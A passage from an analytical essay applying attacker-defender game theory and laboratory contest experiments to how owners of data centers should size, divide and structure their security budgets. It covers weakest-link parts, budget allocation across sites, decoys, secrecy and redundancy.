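Nobody knows m for a data center, and with five parts the recommended budget ranges from 12% to 50% of the system's value depending on m. The owner's expected gain depends much less on m. It is below 7% of v_D in every row with five indispensable parts, and between 58% and 80% with one. An owner who can't estimate m can still be fairly confident that cutting the number of indispensable parts would increase the expected gain a lot.

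Random protection suits patrols, inspections and network monitoring, which an owner can change from day to day, much better than it suits walls, which stay where they are. *The Optimal Defense of Network Connectivity* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2015) describes a model by Marcin Dziubiński and Sanjeev Goyal in which the attacker sees the defenses before choosing targets and any defended site survives. The defender in that model protects either the smallest set of sites that keeps the network connected or nothing. Most data centers have both kinds of defense, so an owner could plan the walls on the assumption that the attacker will see them and keep the patrols irregular.

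### New weapons and new fronts

So far we have assumed that the attacker has one way to attack and a fixed list of parts to target. Relaxing either assumption hurts the defender.

Arce and colleagues gave the attacker a second method, which delivers more force per dollar but comes only in whole units. They had suicide attacks in mind, though they note that aircraft carriers are just as indivisible. In an auction contest with five indispensable parts, v_D = 100 and v_A = 10, an attacker with only conventional force attacks half the time, and the defender's expected gain is 50. Suppose the attacker can also buy units that cost $4 each and deliver as much force as $10 of conventional spending. With $10, it can buy two units and spend the remaining $2 on conventional force, for a total force of 22. Matching that at all five parts would cost the defender 110, more than the system is worth to it,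 so its expected gain falls to zero.

The attacker still strikes only one part at a time, and in this example it uses the stronger method in only 80% of its attacks. If it always used the stronger method, light protection would be useless, and the defender would choose between heavy protection and none. A cheap conventional attack would then succeed whenever the defender had chosen none, so an owner who prepares only for the attacker's most powerful weapon may lose to a weaker one.

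An attacker may also be able to add targets. Kovenock, Mauboussin and Roberson (2010) studied this in *Asymmetric Conflicts with Endogenous Dimensionality* using the Colonel Blotto game, in which two commanders divide fixed forces among several battlefields and whoever sends the larger force to a battlefield wins it. In their version, either side can add battlefields before the fighting starts. The stronger side never does, but the weaker side does if the gap in resources is large enough. The extra battlefields spread the stronger side's forces more thinly and give the weaker side more chances to outnumber them somewhere by luck.

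In the Blotto game both sides count battlefields won, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a system that fails at the first loss. For such a system, in the lottery contest with ρ = 0.2, going from five indispensable parts to six raises the attacker's expected gain from 26% of v_A to 33%. A rival would therefore pay up to 7% of what disruption is worth to it to discover a sixth part. The defender would lose 7% of its own, much larger stake. Owners also add fronts themselves, for example when they give a new contractor remote access to the cooling controls. Any saving on maintenance has to be weighed against the risk of adding one more part that must hold.

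### Systems that contain both structures

A company might have two campuses, either of which could take over the other's work, and a single chip supplier that serves both. The campuses are a best-shot group because one of them is enough. The supplier is a weakest link because both campuses depend on it.

For the auction contest, Kovenock and Roberson's 2017 paper reduces any such mixture to one number, the system's exposure. Each indispensable part adds 1 to it, and each group of k interchangeable parts adds 1/k. The exact threshold is then

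v_D ≥ v_A × exposure

This company's exposure is 1 + 1/2 = 1.5, so defending the system pays as long as ρ is below two thirds. At ρ = 0.2 the equilibrium looks like this:

- The attacker goes after the supplier 20% of the time and the campuses 10% of the time. Otherwise it does nothing.
- When it goes after the campuses, it attacks both with equal force, because winning at one would achieve nothing.
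- The defender spends 10% of v_D on the supplier, on average, and 5% on the campuses together. It protects only one campus at a time and keeps the attacker guessing which.
- The system survives 85% of the time.

Two thirds of the money goes to the supplier, although a campus probably costs more to build than anything the supplier has. The data center company may not be able to pay for another firm's security, so it might instead stockpile chips or sign up a second supplier. A second, fully interchangeable supplier would cut the exposure from 1.5 to 1.

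The 2015 paper handles more complicated systems by listing every minimal cut set, a method that works without any game theory. A minimal cut set is a set of parts whose combined loss would stop the work, but the work would continue if even one of them survived. The defender has to save at least one part in every set, so each set is a best-shot group and the system as a whole is a weakest-link defense.

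Suppose Larkfield's owner wants to avoid any halt in the training run longer than a week. Losing the substation, the network between the buildings or the control software would be enough to cause one, so each forms a set of one. The training data doesn't form a set of one because there is a second copy. The run needs three of the four buildings, so losing any two would stop it, and each of the six possible pairs forms a set.

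The exposure formula assumes that no part belongs to two sets, but here each building belongs to three. Adding up six halves would overstate the danger by giving the buildings an exposure of 3, as much as the substation, the network and the software combined. Even without an exact number, the list shows which parts have no substitute and which an attacker would have to hit in combination.

The list also depends on the goal. If the owner also wanted to keep every experiment running, each building would matter in its own right, and the campus would be closer to a set of separate contests.

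### What a mistake about the structure costs

The company with two campuses and one supplier could misread its position in two ways. If it treated all three as indispensable, it would spend 30% of v_D instead of 15%, and all of the extra money would go to the campuses, leaving the supplier no safer. If it overlooked the supplier, perhaps because each campus has its own purchasing department and its own contract, it would spend 5% of v_D on the campuses and nothing on the supplier. An attacker could then stop the work at almost no cost by sabotaging the supplier, so the 5% would be wasted.

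A milder version of the mistake is to protect every part but budget for the wrong structure. Suppose a system has two parts, ρ is 0.2 and the lottery contest applies. The owner sets a budget for the structure it believes the system has, and the attacker knows the actual structure and anticipates the budget.

| What the owner believes | If both parts must hold | If either part is enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
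| Both must hold | Spends 23%, survives 69% | Spends 23%, no attack |
| Either is enough | Spends 5%, survives 25% | Spends 5%, survives 95% |

An owner who wrongly assumes a backup won't work spends 23% where 5% would have been enough. This deters the attacker, but the owner's expected gain is 13 points lower than it could have been. Wrongly relying on a backup lowers the expected gain by 26 points, and the owner discovers the mistake only after an attack. When the evidence about a backup is unclear, it is safer to assume it won't work until someone has tested it.

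Even a backup that works may add less protection than the best-shot formulas predict. These formulas assume that the attacker must spend separate resources on each part and that each attack succeeds or fails independently. This is doubtful for backups within reach of the same air campaign, like AWS's zones in Bahrain.

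## Check the model against how people attack and defend in experiments

The budgets so far assume that both sides calculate perfectly. Economists and psychologists have tested this assumption by paying people to play similar contests in a laboratory. People on both sides usually spend more than the equilibrium amounts, and attackers tend to concentrate on one big strike.

### Four targets that must all hold

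Kovenock and colleagues tested the weakest-link contest on 96 undergraduates at Purdue University. A defender earned 200 tokens if all four targets held. If at least one target fell, the attacker earned 40 tokens in some rounds and 80 in others. Half the students played under lottery rules and half under auction rules. Everyone played both roles over 40 rounds, with a randomly chosen opponent each time. Players lost whatever they spent, even if they won, and could spend no more in a round than their prize was worth. Four of the 40 rounds counted for pay, at 26 tokens to the dollar, and students took home $25 on average, including a $20 participation fee.

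The table gives total spending on all four targets, with the equilibrium prediction first and the students' average second.

| Contest | Defender spends | Attacker spends | All four targets hold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lottery, v_A = 40 | 64 / 78 | 13 / 18 | 48% / 49% |
| Lottery, v_A = 80 | 53 / 77 | 21 / 31 | 26% / 32% |
| Auction, v_A = 40 | 80 / 98 | 16 / 18 | 60% / 67% |
| Auction, v_A = 80 | 63 / 63 | 25 / 31 | 31% / 32% |

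Survival rates were close to the predictions, mostly because both sides overspent. Under lottery rules, defenders spent an average of 39% of v_D, but with four indispensable parts, no attack justifies spending more than 33%. When v_A was 80, defenders under these rules lost an average of 14 tokens a round and would have done better to spend nothing.

When the attacker's prize doubled, attackers spent more and won more often, as predicted. Defenders in the auction cut their spending by about a third. The model predicted that defenders in the lottery would cut theirs by 18%, but they hardly changed it.

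Under auction rules, attackers struck at most one target, as predicted, in 89% of rounds when v_A was 40 and 81% when it was 80. Those figures include rounds with no attack, and attackers struck exactly one target in 61% and 70% of rounds. Under lottery rules, they should have spread their tokens evenly over all four targets, but they attacked all four in only 24% and 32% of rounds and exactly one in 44% and 46%.

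Kovenock and colleagues suspect that attackers follow a rule of thumb and pick one target because one win is enough. That rule would also explain why the auction attackers matched the theory so well, so their behavior is weaker evidence for the theory than it first appears.

The lottery attackers' mistake also cost them little. Against the equilibrium defense with v_A = 40, the best attack on a single target earns 5.4 tokens on average and the best attack on all four earns 7.8. The difference is worth about ten cents, and only one round in ten counted for pay. A state planning a real operation has much more reason to work out which attack is better.

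### A siege

An attacker can also attack again, as Iran did in Bahrain. In *Fight or Flight?*, Deck and Sheremeta (2012) had 96 students at Chapman University play a siege, a series of battles under auction rules. The attacker needed to win only one battle to get a prize of 50 tokens, while the defender had to win them all.

In theory, reasoning backward from the last battle gives a strict rule for when to give up. Suppose the defender values survival at 150 tokens and faces four battles.

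1. In the fourth battle the defender has 150 at stake against the attacker's 50, and expects to come out 100 ahead.
2. Winning the third battle is therefore worth 100, and the defender expects to come out 50 ahead from there.
3. Winning the second is worth 50, the same as the attacker's prize, so the defender expects to gain nothing.
4. The first battle is then not worth fighting, and the defender should give up at once.

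With three battles the defender should fight, and would win the siege 31% of the time.

In the two versions where defenders should have surrendered immediately, the students gave up by spending nothing in fewer than 5% of first battles. They won 27% of the four-battle sieges but lost 17 tokens on average. In the three-battle siege that was worth fighting, they won 41% of the time but still lost about 7 tokens, because they spent more in each successive battle (27, 33 and then 39 tokens) instead of a steady 25.

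In nearly half of the sieges that lasted at least three battles, the attacker's largest assault was at least ten times the next largest. A run of weak attacks is therefore poor evidence that the attacker is losing interest.

### One target and 650 players

The largest set of results comes from a simpler game. *On Being Unpredictable and Winning* (De Dreu, Gross and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzes nine experiments with 650 participants in all. An attacker and a defender each start a round with 10 units and decide at the same time how many to spend. If the attacker spends more than the defender, the attacker takes everything the defender didn't spend. Otherwise, both keep what they didn't spend.

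In equilibrium, the attacker spends 2.62 units on average, the defender spends 3.38, and the attacker wins about a third of the time. In the experiments, attackers spent 4.40 and defenders spent 5.24. Together they spent 46% of their resources on the conflict, compared with the 30% predicted in equilibrium.

The defenders' higher spending need not reflect fear of loss, since the equilibrium has almost the same gap between the two sides. Chowdhury and Topolyan (2025), in *The attack-and-defense conflict with the gun-and-butter dilemma*, likewise show that a defender may outspend an attacker without any special dislike of losing. The attackers exceeded their equilibrium spending by 68%, compared with 55% for the defenders.

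Nobody who cares only about earnings would spend more than six units in this game. An attacker who spends all 10 can win at most 10, the same amount it would have kept by not attacking. Yet between 17% and 50% of attacks, depending on the experiment, were larger than six. Attackers whose spending varied more from round to round won more often but earned less.

### Why people overspend

Researchers have suggested many causes, including mistakes, impulsiveness, misjudged odds, spite, enjoyment of winning, and a reluctance to write off money already spent. Deck and Sheremeta found that several explanations fit only part of their results. Enjoyment of winning could explain why defenders refuse to surrender, but not why attackers save their resources for one assault. Dislike of risk should have made defenders give up sooner. Inexperience is also a doubtful explanation, since spending showed no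 clear trend over 20 sieges.

De Dreu and colleagues think attackers want to win at any cost. Part of their evidence is that attackers with more testosterone before the game spent more erratically. I would put little weight on this correlation because it comes from two small samples (27 and 106 people).

How well the results apply to governments depends on why the students overspend. If they overspend by mistake, a government with professional analysts may overspend less. If they overspend out of spite or a wish to win, a government may overspend just as much, especially when it is retaliating, as Ukraine was when it struck Yandex.

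### Planning for an opponent who doesn't calculate

In the lottery contest, an overeager attacker justifies at most a modest increase in the defender's budget. Suppose the attacker of a single target spends 40% more than the equilibrium amount. At ρ = 0.1, the defender's best reply rises from 8.3% of v_D to 9.6%, and the target survives 89% of the time instead of 91%. At ρ = 1, the best reply falls slightly, from 25% to 24%, and survival drops to 41%.

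The attackers' habit of striking one target matters even less. In the four-target lottery with v_A = 40, if the attacker spends the students' average of about 18 tokens on one random target, the defender's best reply is to spread 48 tokens evenly, for an expected gain of 33. The equilibrium defense of 64 tokens gains 31. If the attacker spreads the same tokens evenly instead, the equilibrium defense gains only 12, but no other defense does noticeably better. A defender who prepares for a calculating attacker therefore gives up little if the attacker is less sophisticated.

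Deterrence is less dependable. Attackers lost an average of 4.5 tokens a round in the auction with v_A = 40 and 6 in the siege with three battles and v_D = 150, although in theory they should have broken even in both. An owner who has made an attack unprofitable can't assume that nobody will try it.

These games may be more useful as a warning about the owner's own spending. Defenders overspent in nearly every version, sometimes by so much that they would have lost less by surrendering. An owner could guard against this by calculating a spending limit before an attack, when nobody is angry or frightened yet.

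### Predicting the attacker

The experiments that gave defenders better forecasts of the attack found no clear benefit. Hao, Deck and Porter (2015), in *Do Prediction Markets Aid Defenders in a Weak-Link Contest?*, let some defenders see a market in which traders bet on the attacker's next move, but this didn't raise the defenders' win rate.

In *Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026), 80 software and IT workers defended a simulated cloud network with six parts against an AI program that learned from its own results. In each of 40 rounds, the worker chose one part to protect and the program chose one to attack. Half the workers saw probabilities based on the program's attack strategy. In the last ten rounds, these workers protected slightly more data than the others, but the difference could easily be due to chance. However, the study could reliably detect only fairly large effects,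 and everyone's score stayed high because the program could take at most one part per round.

The workers were more likely to protect the same part again after a success than after a failure. Guards may likewise return to wherever they last caught someone, so owners who want irregular patrols should probably draw the schedule at random. Even so, people's choices are hard to predict. When De Dreu and colleagues showed 200 people five rounds of a real contest and asked them to predict the sixth, about three quarters of the predictions were wrong.

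People may not think much about who their opponent is, either. In *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026), more than 200 people submitted plans for a Colonel Blotto game with nine battlefields, first against one another and then against pools that included AI language models, and they hardly changed their plans. The people also beat the models, but the models were from autumn 2025 and today's are much stronger. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, nobody had published a comparison of language models with people in lottery or auction contests. An attacker who plans with current AI may play more like the calculating opponent than a student does.

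### From students to states and firms

These experiments are useful because better evidence is hard to get. Outside a laboratory, nobody can observe what a target is worth to each side or how much the attacker spent, and Deck and Sheremeta note that field tests could be extremely costly. In a laboratory, the researcher knows both values and can change one thing at a time. When Deck and Sheremeta added a fourth battle, the defenders' success rate fell from 41% to 27%. That supports the advice to have fewer parts that must all hold, even though the students didn't follow the equilibrium closely.

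The exact amounts students spent are a much weaker guide. The students risked a few dollars over an hour or so, usually against a stranger they would not knowingly meet again. A data center owner has months to decide, can hire advisers and must justify the budget to investors. The students also couldn't spy on their opponents, and attackers couldn't switch to another owner's site. The siege experiments had several battles, but the prize stayed fixed and the defender couldn't retaliate, so they leave out most of what makes escalation between states dangerous.

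A single player is also a poor model of an organization. *How defense rhetoric escalates intergroup conflict* (Snijder, Gross and De Dreu, 2025) studied contests between groups of three, each with a leader and two followers. According to a University of Zurich summary, leaders often claimed self-defense when the other group posed no threat, and their followers then spent more on fighting. In three experiments with 602 participants, reported in *Prosocial preferences can escalate intergroup conflicts by countering selfish motivations to leave*, defenders were more likely to abandon their group when leaving cost them less. This is a concern for a site like Larkfield, which would need its specialist staff to stay after an attack.

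Experiments of this kind also can't measure which value of m describes drones, intruders or hackers attacking a real data center, because the researchers chose the contest success function themselves and told the players what it was. Their results are evidence about how people behave when m is 1 or when the bigger spender always wins.

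## Divide a fixed budget among one owner's sites

In the contests so far, the owner chose how much to spend in total, but a security manager more often has to divide a fixed budget. Suppose the owner has several separate sites, and the attacker studies their defenses before striking the one that offers the most gain. Protecting one site then makes the others more likely targets, even if the sites share no equipment. This shift is called deflection. An owner of all the sites has to account for the added risk to the others, which separate owners might ignore.

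### Powell's rule

Powell's 2007 paper on defending against terrorism gives a rule for dividing the budget. The owner spends first on the site that offers the attacker the most. Once that site is no more attractive than the second, the owner spends on both, keeping them equally attractive, and adds the third when the first two have fallen to its level. Any site the owner hasn't reached when the budget runs out gets nothing.

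A site's attractiveness is the value of its loss to the attacker multiplied by its vulnerability, which is the chance that an attack on it succeeds. Suppose an owner has a budget of 1 to divide among three sites worth 100, 60 and 20 to the attacker. Suppose also that spending d on a site lowers its vulnerability from 1 to e^(−d), so each extra dollar helps less than the one before.

1. The first site gets all the money until 100 · e^(−d) = 60. This takes ln(100/60) = 0.511.
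2. The owner splits the remaining 0.489 equally between the first two sites, because with this formula equal amounts lower both by the same proportion.
3. The first site ends up with 0.755, the second with 0.245 and the third with nothing.

The attacker can now expect 47 from either of the first two sites and 20 from the third. Moving money between the first two, or from either of them to the third, would raise the attacker's expected gain at one site above 47. The third site gets nothing until the budget exceeds 2.71.

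Ukraine hit three Yandex data centers in less than a week, so assuming a single strike may be optimistic. With this vulnerability formula, though, the same division also minimizes the attacker's total expected gain if it can hit two or all three sites.

The rule also works when the attacker chooses how much to spend. In the lottery contest, an attacker who values a site at A and sees that the owner has spent d on it can gain at most (√A − √d)², net of the attacker's own spending. With a budget of 25, in the same units as the site values, the rule gives about 20 to the first of the same three sites, 5 to the second and again nothing to the third.

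### Leaving a site undefended

Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in *Choosing What to Protect*, show that leaving a site with no protection at all is sometimes the best plan, even for a defender who is unsure what the attacker wants. Bier (2005), in a policy summary with the same title, explains that this is more likely when the budget is small and the sites differ widely in value. In the example, an attack on the third site would certainly succeed, but the attacker would gain less than half of what it can expect elsewhere.

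Their second result is that a site can be too secure, meaning that the owner would be better off if it were easier to attack, even if the extra protection cost nothing. Suppose the attacker values two sites equally, but losing the first would cost the owner 20 and losing the second would cost 100. Attacks on the second succeed half the time, and the owner can't improve that. If attacks on the first site succeed 40% of the time, the attacker goes to the second, and the owner expects to lose 50. If they succeed 60% of the time, the attacker goes to the first, and the owner expects to lose 12.

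Few owners would remove guards for this reason, and their caution is justified because the calculation is badly wrong if they have misjudged the attacker. The result still gives an owner a reason to stop adding protection to a minor site that is already safer than a major one.

Spreading a fixed budget over many similar sites does little to protect any of them. A budget of 1 cuts the vulnerability of a single site to 37%, but if the owner has to spread it over ten equally attractive sites, each is still 90% vulnerable. *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience* defines a system's defensibility as the share of its value that a given defense effort saves. It recommends deterrence or emergency response instead for systems with low defensibility, such as this one. By this measure, an AI company with three very large campuses is easier to defend than a cloud company with a hundred ordinary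 data centers, although losing one campus would hurt the AI company more than losing one data center would hurt the cloud company.

### When the attacker ranks the sites differently

Powell's rule uses the attacker's values. Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, proves that the rule is still best for an owner who cares only about its own losses, provided the owner knows the attacker's ranking and moves first. Such an owner should hold the attacker's best expected gain as low as possible. The attacker then strikes whichever of its equally good targets causes the owner the least loss.

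Suppose the three sites are still worth 100, 60 and 20 to the attacker, but the owner's losses from successful attacks would be 100, 30 and 80. The division stays at 0.755, 0.245 and 0. The attacker is indifferent between the first two sites, so the owner can get it to choose the second by moving a tiny extra amount to the first. The owner's expected loss is then about 23. If the owner instead divided the budget according to its own losses, the second site would get nothing, the attacker would be certain to succeed there, and the owner would lose 30. Powell's rule leaves the third site unprotected despite the owner's potential loss of 80, because the attacker expects to gain more by attacking either of the other two.

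Often the owner doesn't know how the attacker ranks the sites. Suppose losing either of two sites would cost the owner 100 and the attacker wants only one of them, but the owner can't tell which. With a budget of 1, the best plan is to spend it all on the likelier target unless the chance that the attacker wants the other exceeds 27%. At 30%, the less likely target gets about 0.08, and at 50% it gets half. A budget of 2 lowers the threshold to 12%. A vague worry that the attacker has unusual preferences is therefore a weak reason to split a small budget, though it becomes a better reason as the budget grows.

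This calculation depends on the probability that the attacker prefers one site to another, which better intelligence can raise or lower. Wang and Bier (2012), in *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences*, estimate this probability from experts' rankings of targets. They infer from the rankings, which may be incomplete, how much weight an attacker might give to each attribute of a target. A data center owner could do the same by asking several analysts to rank its sites as a particular rival would.

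### When to display defenses and when to hide them

Bier argues that a defender with a sensible plan should usually announce it. Choosing a plan to announce can't leave the defender worse off, because it could always choose the one it would have used in secret. A visible defense can also deter attacks. If an attack costs the attacker 50, a plan that limits its expected gain to 47 makes attacking unprofitable, but this deters the attacker only if it knows about the plan.

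She also gives several exceptions. A defender who has protected the wrong sites should keep that secret. Some attackers, such as hackers who enjoy a challenge, may find a well-defended target more attractive. And some defenses come only in whole units. An airline with enough air marshals for only a third of its flights can't spread them evenly across all of them, so it does better to put one on some flights and keep secret which ones.

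Guo, An and colleagues give an example of this kind in *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*. A police station is equally likely to have one patrol unit or two on any day. Two of its three districts are worth 12 to an attacker and the third is worth 2. With one unit, the police cover each of the first two districts half the time and ignore the third, as Powell's rule would suggest, and expect to lose 6. With two visible units, they cover each of the valuable districts seven eighths of the time and the third a quarter of the time, so the attacker can expect 1.5 from any district.

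Now suppose the police hide the second unit, perhaps by using plainclothes officers. An attacker who sees one unit can't tell a weak day from a strong one, and still expects to gain more on average by attacking the valuable districts than the third. On strong days the police can therefore cover both valuable districts all the time and lose nothing. This works only because weak days do happen, and on those days the police still lose 6.

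Guo and colleagues then change one number, so that the police gain 8 if they catch an attacker in the third district. Displaying both units is then better, because it draws the attacker there and gives the police an expected gain of 0.5 instead of zero. They conclude that hiding resources is better when one side's gain is close to the other's loss, and that displaying them is better when the two sides' interests differ.

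Nikoofal and Zhuang (2015), in *On the Value of Exposure and Secrecy of Defense System*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They find that a government gains much from displaying its defenses only when it and the attacker value targets similarly. The results differ because the police in Guo's example know exactly how the attacker's interests differ from theirs and can exploit it, while the government in Nikoofal and Zhuang's model may be wrong about the attacker's values. If it is wrong, it overprotects some targets and underprotects others, and the attacker can see which. Under secrecy it defends every target to some extent, so its mistakes do less damage. An owner confident of how the attacker ranks its sites therefore has more reason to display its defenses than one who is guessing.

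Visible spending can also reveal a weakness. If an owner suddenly rebuilds the wall around one site, an observer may conclude that the old wall was poor. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, finds that a defender should generally allocate money as if it had no private information about its sites' weaknesses, as long as weak sites are at least as hard to improve as strong ones. If weak sites are easier to improve, fixing them may be worth the risk of drawing attention. Many repairs to software and monitoring are invisible from outside, so an owner can make them without that risk.

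### When decoys pay

A decoy works when the attacker doesn't know which target is valuable. Computer security teams use honeypots, machines that look important but hold nothing of value. If an attacker has one attempt and can't tell the real target from a decoy, one decoy halves the chance that the attack reaches the real target. If spending d on hardening leaves a vulnerability of e^(−d), the owner would have to spend 0.69 to get the same reduction. A second decoy lowers the chance from a half to a third, which is worth another 0.41 of hardening. Each decoy is worth buying if it costs less than the hardening it replaces.

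That cost includes making the decoy look worth attacking. Bier points out that some attackers infer what is valuable from what the defender protects, so a convincing decoy may need real guards or real access controls. This can be cheap for a decoy computer, but not for a decoy campus with a hundred megawatts of chillers. A company with several real campuses can more cheaply use each as a partial decoy for the others by keeping secret which one is running the most important job. Satellite images show the buildings but don't reveal this.

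Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz (2010) find in *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker-defender signaling game* that deception can make security more cost-effective in a repeated contest, sometimes for more than one period.

### Layers inside one site

So far each site has had a single level of protection. A real site might have several layers, such as a fence, a locked server hall and a login on the cooling controls. An attacker has to get past every layer on its route, so the layers along one route form a best-shot defense. But the attacker needs only one open route, so the routes together form a weakest-link defense.

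Security researchers use attack graphs, which map the steps an attacker could take from one stage to the next. In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) use such a graph to divide a fixed budget inside a company's data center. Each dollar spent defending a step makes that step more expensive for the attacker, but less so if the step is hard to defend. The defender tries to minimize the attacker's gain per dollar the attack costs.

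If only one thing inside is worth attacking, the best defense is a perimeter, so the owner spends the entire budget on the narrowest set of steps that every route must cross. If the attacker also gains something on the way in, the best defense has depth. In one example, an attacker can stop at a web server or go on to a more valuable database behind it. Splitting the budget equally limits the attacker's return to 1 for each dollar. Spending everything on the web server raises the return to 5, and spending everything on the database lets the attacker take the web server at no cost.

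An attacker who fails to get past one control can also switch to another route. Tan, Chin and Ling (2026) model this kind of attacker in *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers*. The defender divides a fixed amount of delay among the controls, since delaying everything would make the system unusable for its own staff. According to the paper, earlier work by Ling and others found that planning against an attacker who follows a fixed routine can produce a very poor allocation.

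In one of the paper's examples, the attacker's prize shrinks the longer the attack takes. One route is slow but certain to succeed, while the other starts with a quick step that opens up 20 further controls, each of which the attacker can try once with a 10% chance of success. An attacker who always takes the certain route earns 0.08 of the prize on average, compared with 0.18 for one who starts on the other route and moves from control to control. A defender who assumed the fixed routine would underestimate the attacker's average gain by more than half, and might add its delay in the wrong place.

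Tan and colleagues also show that the attacker does best by scoring each available control and always trying the one with the highest score. Their method computed the scores in under 15 seconds for every network they tested, while a standard solver failed to finish any of them in 15 minutes. This is fast enough for a defender to plan against the adaptive attacker. The method doesn't extend easily to attacks that need several separate successes in any order, because the problem then becomes computationally hard in general.

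### Common errors in dividing a budget

The next table applies some common ways of dividing a budget to the original three sites.

| Plan | Site worth 100 | Site worth 60 | Site worth 20 | Attacker's best expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Powell's rule | 0.755 | 0.245 | 0 | 47 |
| Equal shares | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 72 |
| Everything on the site hit last (worth 60) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
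| By book values of 20, 60 and 100 | 0 | 0.245 | 0.755 | 100 |

Equal shares are easy to recognize because sites of very different importance have the same guard posts and number of cameras. They are also easy to justify in a meeting, since nobody has to explain why one site got nothing. After 2001 the US Congress guaranteed every state 0.75% of certain counterterrorism grants, and California passed a base amount of $5,000 on to each county. Bier quotes an official in a rural county in Washington State: "We're getting stuff we won't use." Fully protecting every site is not a solution either. Liu, Di and colleagues (2019), in *Allocating Limited Resources to Protect a Massive Number of Targets*, note that reserving backup resources for every virtual machine in a data center would almost double its resource use.

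An owner who protects whatever was hit last will shift the security budget after each incident toward the place or method involved. In the table, this leaves the most valuable site exposed. Ignoring past attacks would also be a mistake, as Iran's return to Bahrain showed. Barth and colleagues prove that a defender who gradually shifts money toward the routes attackers have used will, over many attacks, do about as well as the best fixed plan, even without knowing the attacker's goals. The proof requires that the defender can survive every attack and move money freely. These conditions fit a team of network analysts much better than a substation, where the first successful attack could stop work for a year and the owner can't move a wall once it is built.

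An owner who ranks sites by accounting value ends up with a security plan that follows the order of the asset register. In the table, the site worth most to the attacker is an old campus whose equipment the company has largely written off, while the site with the highest book value is a new campus that has hardly started work. Replacing book values with a risk score doesn't solve the problem if the score treats the chance of attack as fixed. *Defending Against Strategic Terrorists Over the Long Run* (2006), a working paper by Powell, criticized the Department of Homeland Security's approach to risk on these grounds and warned that it could misallocate a significant amount of money. An owner who uses such scores should recalculate them after each draft of the budget, because the planned spending changes where the attacker would go.

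## Choose between protection, spare capacity and fast recovery

The budgets so far have bought only hardening, which makes an attack less likely to succeed. An owner can also pay for spare capacity, so that a successful attack stops less of the work, or for recovery, so that the work restarts sooner. Each investment lowers a different factor in the expected loss:

expected loss = chance of a successful attack × share of the work it stops × length of the outage × cost of a day with no work at all

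Suppose Larkfield, whose computing costs $9.3 million a day, has a 5% chance each year of losing the whole campus for 200 days. The expected loss is $93 million a year. Halving the chance of the loss, the share of the campus lost or the length of the outage would each save $46.5 million a year, so the owner should start with whichever is cheapest to halve. Halving a second factor would save only about $23 million more, because the expected loss would already be down to $46.5 million. An owner who approves a wall, spare capacity and a repair contract separately, judging each against the original $93 million, will probably spend too much.

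This arithmetic leaves out the fact that money spent on spare sites can't also protect them, and that a plan for fast recovery may change how much the attacker wants to attack.

### More sites or stronger sites

*Protection vs. redundancy in homogeneous parallel systems* (Levitin and Hausken, 2008) models a defender who divides a fixed budget between building identical sites and protecting them. The attacker then spreads its own budget evenly over all or some of the sites, and a contest success function gives the chance that each site falls.

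Suppose the defender has a budget of 10, each site costs 2 to build, and any one site can do all the work. The attacker has a budget of 5 and must destroy every site, so its best plan is to split the money evenly among them. With two sites, the defender has 6 left to spend on protection, or 3 per site, and the attacker spends 2.5 on each. In the lottery contest, each site falls with probability 2.5/(2.5 + 3), or 45%, and both fall with probability 21%. The table shows the chance of losing every site.

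| Sites | Protection per site | m = 0.5 | Lottery (m = 1) | m = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 44% | 38% | 28% |
| 2 | 3 | 23% | 21% | 17% |
| 3 | 1.33 | 15% | 17% | 23% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 14% | 26% | 55% |

The best number of sites is four when m = 0.5, three in the lottery contest (m = 1) and two when m = 2. The more decisive the contest, the more the defender should favor protection over extra sites. The odds that a site holds are (protection/attack)^m, and adding a third site cuts total protection from 6 to 4. That lowers the odds at each site by 18% when m = 0.5, by 33% when m = 1 and by 56% when m = 2. In the auction contest, a defender with one or two sites would never lose any, because it outspends the attacker at each, but a defender with three would be certain to lose them all.

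The pattern doesn't depend on the defender having the larger budget. If the attacker's budget rises from 5 to 12, three sites are still best at m = 1 and two at m = 2, although the chance of total loss rises to 42% and 64% respectively.

The chance that the work stops depends heavily on how many sites it needs. If it needs two sites instead of one, three sites are still best in the lottery contest, but the work stops 58% of the time instead of 17%. A training run that uses most of a company's chips is even more vulnerable, because the company has nowhere else to run it.

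### Splitting a site without adding capacity

In *How drone warfare is rewriting the economics of infrastructure*, Stein (2026) argues as an investor that an owner can gain safety just by dividing one large site into several small ones. Many modular sites may look inefficient, he says, but each is a less valuable target, and losing one costs less in repairs and lost production.

*Efficiency of Even Separation of Parallel Elements with Variable Contest Intensity* (Hausken and Levitin, 2008) shows that splitting alone doesn't help if the attacker can reach every site. Suppose the defender has 10 to spend on protection, the attacker has 5, and the contest intensity m is 1. A single site falls a third of the time. If the defender splits it into four equal sites at no cost, each still falls a third of the time, because both sides now divide their budgets across four sites. The expected loss is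 a third of the capacity either way.

Stein's argument works better if the attacker can strike only once. The attacker would then spend 5 against a part protected by 2.5 and win two thirds of the time, but it would destroy only a quarter of the capacity, so the expected loss falls to 17%. Yandex's experience suggests that an owner shouldn't count on a single strike. Splitting the site is harmful if the work needs all four parts at once, because an attacker that spreads its money evenly across them would stop the work 80% of the time.

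Splitting a site can be worth a lot when there is spare capacity. Suppose that in Hausken and Levitin's model both sides have equal budgets, m = 1, and either half of a divided site can do all the necessary work. The owner could then spend up to 59% of its security budget on dividing the site and still be safer than with one well-protected site.

Dividing a site can also change m. Hausken and Levitin give the example of missiles with limited accuracy, which are less likely to hit a small building than a sprawling one. With smaller buildings, the outcome depends more on luck and less on spending, which helps the side with less money. If the attacker has 3 to spend and the defender 2, lowering m from 2 to 1 reduces the chance of losing a site from 69% to 60%. If the defender has 3 and the attacker 2, the same change raises it from 31% to 40%. A company is more likely to be the poorer side against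 a hostile state and the richer side against a few intruders.

### Spares that fail together

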